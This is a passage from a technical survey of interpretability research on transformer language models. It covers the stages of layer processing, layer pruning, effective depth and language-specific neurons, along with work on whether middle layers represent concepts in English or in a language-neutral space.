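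To study the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which "bank" does not in "river bank" and "bank robbery". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The logit lens showed no confident prediction of the next token in the early and middle layers.

They infer that the model has built semantic features by this point but does not yet use them for prediction. The probe supports only the first claim, because a model may well use a word's meaning to build further features before any candidate prediction appears.

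Research on Claude, a much newer model, also points to the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare some of Claude's internal states to thoughts that people can describe and reason with. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate these states in "a band of intermediate layers". This fits the idea that content is easiest to put into words after the model has processed the input and before it chooses the next token. It doesn't mean that the middle layers all do the same job or that any one of them is indispensable.

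### Candidates and sharpening

For the last two stages, Lad and colleagues classified MLP neurons by how their output vectors directly affect the logits. A "prediction neuron" strongly raises the logits of a small set of tokens and has little effect on the rest. A "suppression neuron" strongly lowers the logits of a small set.

Prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through the model. As their numbers grow, the logit lens reading approaches the model's final output. In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber them, the MLP blocks write larger vectors, and the output distribution becomes narrower. The larger vectors give the last blocks more influence on the residual stream, which has been growing layer by layer.

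The match between the neuron counts and the logit lens is less informative than it looks, because both measures depend on the unembedding. If middle layers use directions that don't affect the unembedding's output, both measures will miss useful neurons and predictions in those layers.

In a separate test, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 prediction neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of these neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. The neurons therefore carry complementary information, but the researchers did not ablate them to test whether the model combines this information as the probes do.

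One intervention supports the sharpening stage. Lad and colleagues took a block of five layers and repeated each layer once. Doing this in the second half of the model narrowed the output distribution, and doing it at around 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark results.

Ordinary candidate-building could produce the same narrowing. Suppose a block raises the lead of "Dublin" over "Paris" from 1.0 to 2.0, which takes its probability from 0.73 to 0.88. If the second pass adds another 1.0, the probability reaches 0.95 without the block suppressing anything. Isolating sharpening would require repeating or removing only the suppression neurons. McGrath and colleagues provide some independent support for suppression in late layers, having found that late MLP blocks in Chinchilla normally suppress the leading answer. But suppressing the leading answer widens the distribution, so suppression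 does not always sharpen it.

### Pruning up to half of the layers

If a model can lose one layer, it may be able to lose many. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the stream before and after it at the last token of a text:

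$$d=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}$$

A distance of 0 means the block leaves the stream's direction unchanged, and 0.5 means it turns the stream by a right angle. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest distance, which was usually deep in the model but did not include the final layer. They then "healed" the model by training it a little more on general web text.

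On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy held up until the researchers had removed a certain share of the layers. It then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing.

| Models | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapses |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Results were similar on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Performance fell first on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. In Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning lowered performance on both. The need to write a long answer does not explain this by itself, because MMLU performance stayed robust to pruning even when the model had to write out its reasoning first.

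Gromov and colleagues conclude that shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge, while deeper ones matter more for reasoning. The claim about shallow layers is fairly convincing for the facts that MMLU tests. A short round of training on web text is unlikely to have taught the model all those facts again, so the remaining layers must have held enough of them. Meng and colleagues' tracing results, which peak about a third of the way up GPT-2 XL, also support it. But the deeper layers could have held copies of the same facts, and a model needs less information to choose the right option out of four than to produce the answer unaided.

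Healing also makes it hard to say that the deleted layers did nothing. In another experiment, Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, accuracy on questions quickly fell to near chance, but with healing it was about as good as with the more careful choice of block. The removed layers therefore look necessary until the model is retrained. Gromov and colleagues think healing mainly repairs the mismatch where the two remaining parts of the model meet. Even so, it changes the surviving layers, and the experiment was meant to reveal what they did before that change.

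Average loss on text can also hide serious damage. After healing, the loss of Llama-2-70B rose slowly and smoothly until the researchers had removed at least 80% of its layers. It didn't jump at 40–50%, where the model lost its ability to answer the exam questions.

### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

Pruning can't show what the later layers do in an intact model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the layers above it changed. If $c_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ normally adds to the stream and $\bar c_\ell$ is what it adds when an earlier layer is missing, the effect is

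$$\frac{\lVert c_\ell-\bar c_\ell\rVert}{\lVert c_\ell\rVert}$$

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a model strongly affected the layers above it. Skipping a layer in the second half affected later layers much less, but changed the prediction of the current token about as much. When they skipped a layer only at earlier positions, skipping those in the second half barely affected later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and does not compute intermediate results for later use.

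Part of this follows from the architecture. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so whatever layer 70 writes at one position can reach later positions only through the last ten. A layer's influence on later tokens should therefore fall with depth in any transformer. That decline would normally be gradual, but Csordás and colleagues found an abrupt change near the middle. At about the same depth, the layers' outputs became smaller relative to the residual stream and began to reinforce its direction, whereas the outputs of many earlier layers had partly opposed it.

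The same researchers also tested whether models use more layers on harder problems. They computed the average depth of the layers that influenced later tokens, using mathematics problems of different difficulty and questions with different numbers of reasoning steps. The average depth did not increase with difficulty. A model can still solve a long problem by writing down each intermediate result, because the next pass then takes that text as input at the first layer.

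Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights from those of one with 1.5 billion. Each layer of the larger model was easiest to predict from a layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. They infer that the larger model stretches the same computation over more layers. But the part of each state that the maps fail to predict could still come from computation the smaller model doesn't do.

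Most of the experiments on layer effects used only ten GSM8K problems, and there were only 20 examples per difficulty level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights also underuse their depth. This includes versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning, so such training does not seem to change the pattern. The paper acknowledges that measures of effective depth need more validation. However, Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so fixed depth is not inevitable.

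Some models may have more layers they can do without than others. In an exploratory comparison of eight models, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that models with a lower effective depth relative to their number of layers could lose more layers before perplexity rose substantially. The same measure was a poor guide to which layer to remove.

### Abilities that ordinary tests miss

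Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* that a middle layer can matter a lot for some tasks even when removing it barely affects others. They removed single layers from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Removing some layers made almost no difference. Removing certain others caused a sharp drop on the math test GSM8K or on a programming test, while news summaries stayed about as good as before.

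Qwen and Llama still produced fluent text when layers near the worst ones were removed, so garbled output alone does not explain the drops. Removing layer 24 of Mistral made the model ramble after a valid answer but did not lower its scores. To isolate arithmetic, Shrestha and colleagues asked for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle of Llama. Removing layer 23 of Qwen led to many more unmatched brackets in its code.

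The result for Llama fits the finding that much of Llama-3.1-8B's addition depends on a group of neurons in layer 18. It also shows why an average over ordinary text can mislead. If one token in 500 is the result of a sum, a model that gets every sum wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy. A layer can therefore seem almost redundant by Lad and colleagues' measure and still be essential for arithmetic.

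The layers whose removal hurt performance were at different depths in different models, so these results don't support a simple division into shallow layers for knowledge and deep layers for reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that removing early or middle layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. The losses from removing early layers were moderate, at up to six percentage points.

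Shrestha and colleagues then tried to restore pruned models by training them on answers from the intact model. After losing a quarter of its layers, Llama recovered to about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write an answer. In a more favourable test, they retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K problems and tested the models on new problems of the same kind. Pruning had reduced Llama's score to 0.9% and Qwen's to 2.1%.

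| Model | GSM8K accuracy, intact | Best accuracy after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral | 46.1% | 11.3% |

The large recovery in Llama and Qwen after modest retraining means that the remaining layers could take over much of the lost work. The deleted layers may still have been doing that work before they were removed. More retraining might have closed the remaining gaps, so the gaps don't prove that the ability can exist only in the deleted layers.

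Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers, was trained on about 94 billion more tokens, yet Shrestha and colleagues still found large deficits in simple arithmetic. Minitron's developers report stronger performance after additional training that included mathematics and code, so at least some of the lost ability can return when the training targets it.

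## Language-specific neurons in the first and last layers

The layers near the ends of a model, where deletion usually does the most damage, also have to deal with a particular language. The first layers receive French or Japanese tokens, and the last ones must favour next tokens in the right language. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) traced this work to small groups of neurons near both ends of LLaMA-2. Later studies also found that such neurons can change the language a model answers in. But newer models seem to have few of them in the early layers, so it is less clear that they are generally found at both ends.

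### An entropy score for each neuron

Tang and colleagues gave each model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and counted how often each neuron was active, meaning that its activation was above zero. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron is active, its score is the entropy of these rates after dividing them by their sum:

$$p'_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad \mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_k p'_k\ln p'_k$$

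Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low if most of a neuron's activity falls in one or two languages. Here are some invented neurons in a model tested on four languages.

| Activation rates | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.02 | 1.15 |
| 0.95, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 1.39 |

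The rates in the first row sum to 0.66, so the normalised shares are 0.91 for one language and 0.03 for each of the other three. Their entropy is about 0.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), against a maximum of ln 4, or 1.39. The fourth neuron is active more than twice as often in one language as in the others, yet its score is close to the maximum. The third neuron also scores high, although it is quiet in only one language, which is just as informative. The measure therefore favours neurons that are nearly silent outside one or two languages.

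A neuron with activation rates of 0.006 in one language and 0.0002 in three others would also have an entropy of 0.40, although it rarely activates in any of them. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues require a neuron's rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all rates, which is 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They then keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Because this quota is fixed, the method will label some neurons "language-specific" in any model, and only an intervention can show whether the label is accurate.

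### Two peaks in LLaMA-2 and one in BLOOM

The largest LLaMA-2 has 80 layers and 2.29 million neurons, so the quota comes to about 23,000 language-specific neurons. With seven languages, the second layer had around 7,000, counting a neuron once for each language it is specific to. Layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and each of the last four had over 1,000. A smaller peak around layer 60 came mostly from French, Spanish and Indonesian.

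English had only 836 language-specific neurons, while the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each. Tang and colleagues suspect that English needs fewer because it makes up 89.7% of the training text. Another possible reason is that LLaMA-2 also uses its English neurons on French and Japanese text. Their activity would then be spread over several languages, and their entropy would be too high for them to count as specific to English.

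BLOOM was trained on a more even mix of languages, and its language-specific neurons are mostly in the last layers. In the version with 7.1 billion weights and 30 layers, the first 20 layers hold about 1% of these neurons and the last five hold about 89%, again counting shared neurons once per language. Nearly half of the total belongs to Indonesian, which has the least training data of the six languages. The paper's general claim that these neurons are mainly in the bottom and top layers fits LLaMA-2, but its counts for BLOOM show a concentration only in the top layers.

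### What happens without the neurons

Tang and colleagues set the neurons for one language at a time to zero in LLaMA-2, BLOOM and three other models. Perplexity rose mainly in that language. They also had GPT-4 grade the largest LLaMA-2's answers to open questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Language of the question | Intact | Random neurons off | Its own neurons off | Most harmful other set off |
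|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Performance in each language drops most when its own neurons are removed, but the sets are far from separate. Removing the Spanish neurons harms French answers almost as much as removing the French ones does. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the languages' shared characters.

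A low grade could mean that the model can no longer understand the question or can no longer write a decent answer. One example suggests that the problem is in the writing. Asked in simplified Chinese to describe the view from the top of Everest, the model without its Chinese neurons still wrote as a climber on the summit, but in a jumble of traditional characters and English.

### Steering a model into another language

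The reverse intervention switches a language's neurons on. LLaMA-2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of that language's neurons to their average for the language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 73% to 90% for French, with similar gains for other languages. GPT-4's grades for the answers changed much less, and for Vietnamese they fell slightly.

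Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, selected neurons by average precision instead of entropy. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged each neuron's output over each text and ranked the texts by that average. A neuron's average precision measures how well its ranking puts texts in one language, such as French, ahead of the rest. They kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. The low-scoring neurons are ones whose output drops on French text, a type the entropy score tends to miss.

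They also define neurons more broadly. They count 1.36 million in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while Tang and colleagues count 352,000. The larger figure matches the total number of outputs from all the weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks.

During generation, Kojima and colleagues fixed all 2,000 neurons at their median values for the chosen language. With no prompt, this raised the share of texts in that language, averaged over the six languages, from 12.3% to 92.7% in a small BLOOM model and from 14.5% to 35.7% in Llama 2. Fixing only one of the two groups worked less well. They then asked Llama 2 to translate English into "a target language" without naming one. Fixing the German neurons raised the share of outputs in German from zero to 66%, and many of the outputs were real translations. The smaller BLOOM and XGLM models also switched language more often, but most of their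 outputs were not translations.

Naming a language in the prompt largely removed the effect. When the request was for German, forcing the neurons of any other language produced that language in at most 3% of cases. The one clear exception was a request for Japanese, where forcing the Chinese neurons put 96% of the output in Chinese. Kojima and colleagues suggest that naming a language activates its own neurons, which then compete with the forced ones. Arora and colleagues, who studied neuron circuits, found no single neuron that controls the output language.

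Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Arithmetics* that the details of the intervention matter too. They used the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy to try to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a different language from the question. They tested 21 languages with six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?"

| Change to the target language's neurons | Alone | With the question language's neurons off |
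|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with the average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the average to the activation | 43.3% | 55.4% |

Gurgurov and colleagues think adding works better because it preserves more of the context. Adding may also simply have a stronger effect, since a neuron that is already active ends up above its usual value. Success was most common for languages such as Chinese, Japanese and German, which are probably well represented in the training data.

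They also asked English questions while switching off the neurons for one major language after another. Without its English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian, and with more languages off it switched to Arabic, Thai or Chinese. Some answers stayed in English throughout. Removing a language's neurons makes that language less likely, but evidently doesn't remove everything the model needs to write it.

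### Understanding a language and writing it

Switching these neurons off seems to harm understanding in some layers but not others. The best evidence comes from *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested early, middle and late layers separately. The models were Vicuna (a fine-tuned Llama 2) and an instruction-tuned Mistral, both with 7 billion weights.

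Their units are rows and columns of the weight matrices, in attention as well as in MLP blocks. A unit $N$ matters for a document $c$ if zeroing it changes what its layer passes on:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(N\mid c)=\lVert T_{\setminus N}(h)-T(h)\rVert_2$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input on that document, $T(h)$ is the layer's output and $T_{\setminus N}(h)$ is the output without the unit. A unit belongs to a language if its importance exceeds a threshold on every document in that language.

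Under this definition, a language-specific unit can also be important in other languages. This weakens the paper's most striking result. Switching off about 0.13% of the units in Vicuna cut its average score for summaries in four languages from 26.6 to 0.37, while switching off random units had no such effect. But the set included units that also matter for English, so removing them may have damaged the model's general abilities. When Zhao and colleagues excluded the units associated with English and switched off only the remaining language-specific units in the last layers, scores for summaries in other languages fell by just 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral.

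The table shows what happened to reading comprehension, in percentage points. The other languages are German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian.

| Language units switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layers | −0.5 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Middle layers | −15.9 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.7 |
| Last layers | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

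Removing the language-specific units in the first layers noticeably harmed comprehension, almost only in languages other than English. Removing random units from the same layers changed little. Results were similar on mathematics problems. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the language-specific units everywhere except in the middle layers' attention, Mistral's accuracy stayed about the same in English but fell by 8.0 points in other languages.

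Zhao and colleagues chose the boundaries between first, middle and last layers using the Chinese part of the same comprehension test, so the split into three may look cleaner on this test than it would on another. Still, the harm in five languages and two models is hard to explain if the early units had nothing to do with understanding.

The result for the last layers is more surprising, because steering suggests that late neurons strongly influence the output language, yet they hardly seem necessary for it. Both can be true if many other parts of the model also make French output more likely. The name movers in GPT-2 Small similarly influence the output without being necessary for it.

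Zhao and colleagues also tested training the units instead of removing them. They tuned only the units for one language at a time, using 400 documents each in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili. Average scores over four kinds of task rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points in those languages, while tuning random units did nothing. But English improved by 3.5 points, more than any of the languages used for training. This looks like a sign that the units are not very specific, although Zhao and colleagues see it as a benefit of keeping each language's parameters separate.

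### How stable the labels are

Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) argue against giving neurons fixed labels in *Sharing Matters*. They translated test items into ten languages and checked which neurons were active at the last token. For each item, they sorted neurons into four types: active in all ten languages, in some, in one or in none. In BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, almost no neuron kept the same type across all the items of a task.

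That standard is so strict that even a neuron with low entropy would be expected to fail it. If the neuron in the first row of the earlier table activates independently in each language, it is active in the first language and silent in the other three on 0.60 × 0.98³, or 56%, of items. The chance of this happening on ten items in a row is 0.3%. So the result is compatible with a strong statistical preference for one language. But it does rule out a neuron that is active whenever the text is in French, and it shows that a neuron's activity also depends on what the text is about.

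Wang and colleagues also found that the neurons active in all ten languages matter most for the answers. Disabling them lowered performance by up to 91.6%. In a test of factual knowledge, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers. But related languages share many of the neurons identified by the entropy score. In Llama-3.1, for instance, most Swedish neurons are also Danish neurons.

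### Why newer models lack the early peak

Gurgurov and colleagues applied the entropy score to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, a multilingual family. In all four models, most language-specific neurons were in later layers. In Llama-3.1, which has 32 layers, they were concentrated in layers 17 to 28 and peaked at 27 and 28. Gurgurov and colleagues cite Mondal and colleagues, who found similar results in other recent multilingual models, and two studies that used sparse autoencoders and found language features in middle to late layers.

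Outside its first layer, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 already had its peak in language-specific neurons at layer 27 of 32, which suggests that these neurons did not move upwards between LLaMA-2 and Llama-3.1. The first layer held about 23% of the total in LLaMA-2, but Llama-3.1 lacks this concentration, and its lower layers have only modest bumps around layers 3–4 and 8–9.

| Work | Units | Models | Where the language-specific units are |
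|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | MLP neurons | LLaMA-2 | First layers and upper layers |
| Tang and colleagues | MLP neurons | BLOOM, 7.1 billion weights | Last layers |
| Kojima and colleagues | Attention and MLP outputs | XGLM, BLOOM up to 3 billion, Llama 2 | First and last few layers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns of weight matrices | Mistral | Attention: fewer in the middle. MLP: even throughout |
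| Gurgurov and colleagues | MLP neurons | Llama-3.1, Mistral-Nemo, Aya-Expanse | Later layers |

Gurgurov and colleagues name architecture and training data as likely reasons, but they test neither. The share of English in the training data can't be the whole explanation. It could help explain why LLaMA-2, which was trained mostly on English, differs from BLOOM, which was not, because an English-centred model might need many early neurons to convert other languages into a form its middle layers can use. But Llama-3.1 has no large early peak, even though only about 5% of its training text is in other languages. However, Meta trained Llama-3.1 on far more text in total, including text in other languages.

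The tokeniser is another possible explanation. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which breaks words in most languages other than English into many pieces. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and BLOOM about 250,000. Since early layers join word pieces into words, a small vocabulary would require more language-specific processing in those layers. That would fit all the entropy counts, but none of these studies varies the tokeniser while keeping the rest of the model the same.

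Selecting neurons by average precision finds language-specific neurons in BLOOM's first layers, while selecting them by entropy finds practically none there. This suggests that the selection rule can make an early peak appear or disappear, although the two studies also used different sizes of BLOOM and different units, so the comparison isn't controlled. For example, a first-layer neuron that responds to common French word endings might separate French texts from others very well but be active on far fewer than half of French tokens, so the entropy method would discard it.

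Both studies used the same score, so the score alone can't explain the difference between LLaMA-2 and Llama-3.1. But the studies used different texts and languages, and the choice of languages matters because the number of neurons selected is fixed. At the 1% level, about 4,600 neurons are selected in Llama-3.1, and Tibetan alone accounts for 1,492. Tibetan's neurons are among the most concentrated in deep layers, and without them, more early neurons for other languages might have been selected. This is probably not the main cause, because the late peak appears in each of the 21 languages separately. Running the search on both models with the same texts and languages would show how much of the shift comes from the models themselves.

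The shift also changes the effect of turning the neurons off. In Llama-3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues turned off the French neurons, turned on the Korean ones and asked the model in French for its name. It gave a Korean name in a Korean sentence, so it had understood the question. This is one very easy example, and they systematically checked only the language of the answers. But it is what one would expect if the neurons selected in newer models mostly affect the output.

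### Tuning only the last layers

A model can solve a task and still give the answer in the wrong language. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving models English instructions and a question in another language. The models were supposed to answer in the language of the question. Qwen-3-32B often solved the problems but answered mostly in English. To correct this, the researchers trained only its last two layers, which hold 1.5 billion of its 32 billion weights. They used questions on five business subjects, with worked reasoning in the language of each question.

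The table gives Qwen's results on these mixed prompts. For the random-layers control, they trained randomly chosen layers instead.

| Measure | Before | All layers tuned | Last two tuned | Random layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, right language | 6.8% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 53.8% |
| Mathematics, task score | 57.0% | 87.0% | 84.6% | 0.0% |
| Reading, right language | 11.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
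| Reading, task score | 52.7% | 51.9% | 53.5% | 1.1% |

Tuning only two layers keeps a model in the requested language nearly as well as tuning all 64. On a harder reading test with misleading English answers in the prompt, 97.6% of answers were in the right language after two-layer tuning, compared with 76.0% after full tuning. In BLOOM, training the last layer alone controlled the choice of language about as well as full training. That layer has about 7% of the model's weights, somewhat more than the 3–5% that the abstract gives for the method. BLOOM solved few of the mathematics problems either way, so its results are weak evidence about whether the method preserves abilities.

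The experiment is weaker evidence of where the output language is normally determined. Training the last layers can change that language even if earlier layers normally determine it, just as an edit can insert a fact into a layer that never stored it. The control adds little support. Its near-zero scores mean that tuning random layers wrecked the model, possibly because the training settings didn't suit those layers. Tuning two neighbouring middle layers, with settings chosen for them, would be a fairer comparison. The rise in mathematics scores also suggests that Qwen learned something from the training besides which language to use, such as how to lay out its reasoning and answer.

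### Shared and language-specific weights

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights instead of neurons. They fine-tuned six models from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on English, Chinese and French, and scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient. Some weights were important in all three languages, and others mainly in one. They then zeroed the top 1% of either group.

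Cui and colleagues measured the damage by using each model's final-layer states to predict human brain activity. The activity came from scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language, and the models processed the same text. Zeroing the shared weights lowered the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60% on average. Zeroing the weights for one language had a smaller effect, which was strongest for native speakers of that language. Zeroing the English or French weights affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers.

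The first result mostly reflects a broken model. Removing the shared weights raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, so the model could hardly predict anything. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose comparing lesions that damage language modelling equally. The single-language lesions are more informative because the models kept working and the harm was selective. They support the idea that a model has some parts that matter mainly for one language and a larger set that it uses for all languages.

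They don't show which layers contain either set. Cui and colleagues took the shared weights evenly from every layer, so the even spread is part of the design, not a finding. Because they read only the final layer, a weaker prediction for French speakers could come from damage to the early processing of French text or to the last steps before the output.

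## What language the middle layers work in

Language-specific neurons sit mostly near the output and, in some models, also near the input. The layers in between could do the same work for every language, but researchers disagree about how they do it. Some think that models translate a text into English, solve the task in English and translate the answer back. Others think that models use shared concepts that belong to no language, although these lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. Still others think that the language of a text remains recognisable at every depth, which seems to rule out language-neutral layers.

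Martins and Dunn (2026) argue in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* that language identity persists throughout the model. They count Zhao and colleagues among those who think models translate internally, but add that Zhao and colleagues found that a Chinese version of Llama translates into Chinese rather than English. A model's working language might therefore be the one that dominates its training text.

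### English words on the way to Chinese ones

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues gave Llama-2 prompts with an obvious next word. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur", so the correct next word was 花, the Chinese for "flower". Other prompts required the model to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. The Chinese words and their English equivalents were all single tokens, so the researchers could use the logit lens to read each word's probability at every layer.

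In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only in the last layers. The table shows these three phases in the largest model, which has 80 layers, translating into Chinese.

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | More likely version |
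|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

An even choice among all 32,000 tokens would give an uncertainty of about 15 bits, so the lens shows almost nothing in the first 40 layers. Token energy measures how closely a state $h$ lines up with the vectors $u_w$ that produce the logits. If $v$ is the number of tokens, then

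$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_w\cos^2(u_w,h)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{w,w'}\cos^2(u_w,u_{w'})}$$

A typical token vector would score about 100% on this scale.

Wendler and colleagues prefer the idea that Llama-2 works in a concept space, which is biased towards English because most of the training text was English. The model appears to translate "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花, but they doubt this explanation because a token energy of 20% means that most of the state lies in directions with little effect on the logits.

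A hypothetical model with two dimensions, one for the concept and one for the language, shows what such a bias would look like through the lens. Its token vector for "flower" is (0.8, −0.6) and its vector for 花 is (0.5, 0.6), so the English word is more closely tied to the concept.

| State | Logit of "flower" | Logit of 花 | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only: (10, 0) | 8 | 5 | 0.95 |
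| Concept and Chinese: (10, 5) | 5 | 8 | 0.05 |

If a model's concept space were biased toward English, the lens would show English first and Chinese later, even though the first state contained nothing about language. The lens therefore can't distinguish this model from one that translates through English. The low token energy means that concepts could be in the part of the state that the lens misses, but doesn't show that they are.

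Part of the English phase may also come from the tokeniser. When Llama-2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of its English equivalent. In German, French and Russian, where 45% to 87% of the test words took more than one token, the probability of the English word still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is smaller for words that have their own token.

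### Moving a concept into another language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test the idea of shared concepts. They took a prompt for translating "book" from German into Italian and copied the state at its last token into a prompt for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the answer depended on which layer they patched.

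| Patched layer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

At the last token, the output language is therefore fixed before the concept. A patch at layer 14 replaces the instruction to write Chinese with one to write Italian, but later layers still copy the concept from the French word "citron". Because a patch fails whenever later layers bring in the original information again, the boundaries in the table show when the last token stops receiving each kind of information. The model may have computed that information much earlier at another position.

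To change the concept without the language, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word being translated, from a chosen layer upwards. If they started at layer 15 or below, the model gave "book" in Chinese. This would work if the model had one shared concept of a book, but also if it had a separate German one and could translate from German into Chinese. To distinguish the two, they averaged states from five prompts with different input and output languages. Suppose each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$. The average is then

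$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C+z_{\ell_i})=z_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}$$

and the concept survives intact. If every language had its own version of the concept, the average should be a mixture that the model can't use.

The average made the right Chinese word more likely than a single state did. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not help, so the mix of languages seems to matter. Five other models showed the same improvement, including Aya 23, which was trained to be multilingual. When Dumas and colleagues patched an average into a prompt for a dictionary definition, Llama 2's definitions were about as good as when the word itself was in the prompt.

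These experiments are good evidence that the model doesn't have a separate set of concepts for each language, at least for simple words. They don't rule out that it translates words into English internally. If it turned the German, Dutch and Russian words for "book" into the English word, averaging their representations would still give the representation of the English word, which the model could then translate into Chinese.

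The order of language and concept may also depend on the task. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) finds that models recalling a fact first determine the relation in the question, such as "capital of", and then the language. A translation prompt names its output language and gives several examples in it, which might let the model determine the language sooner.

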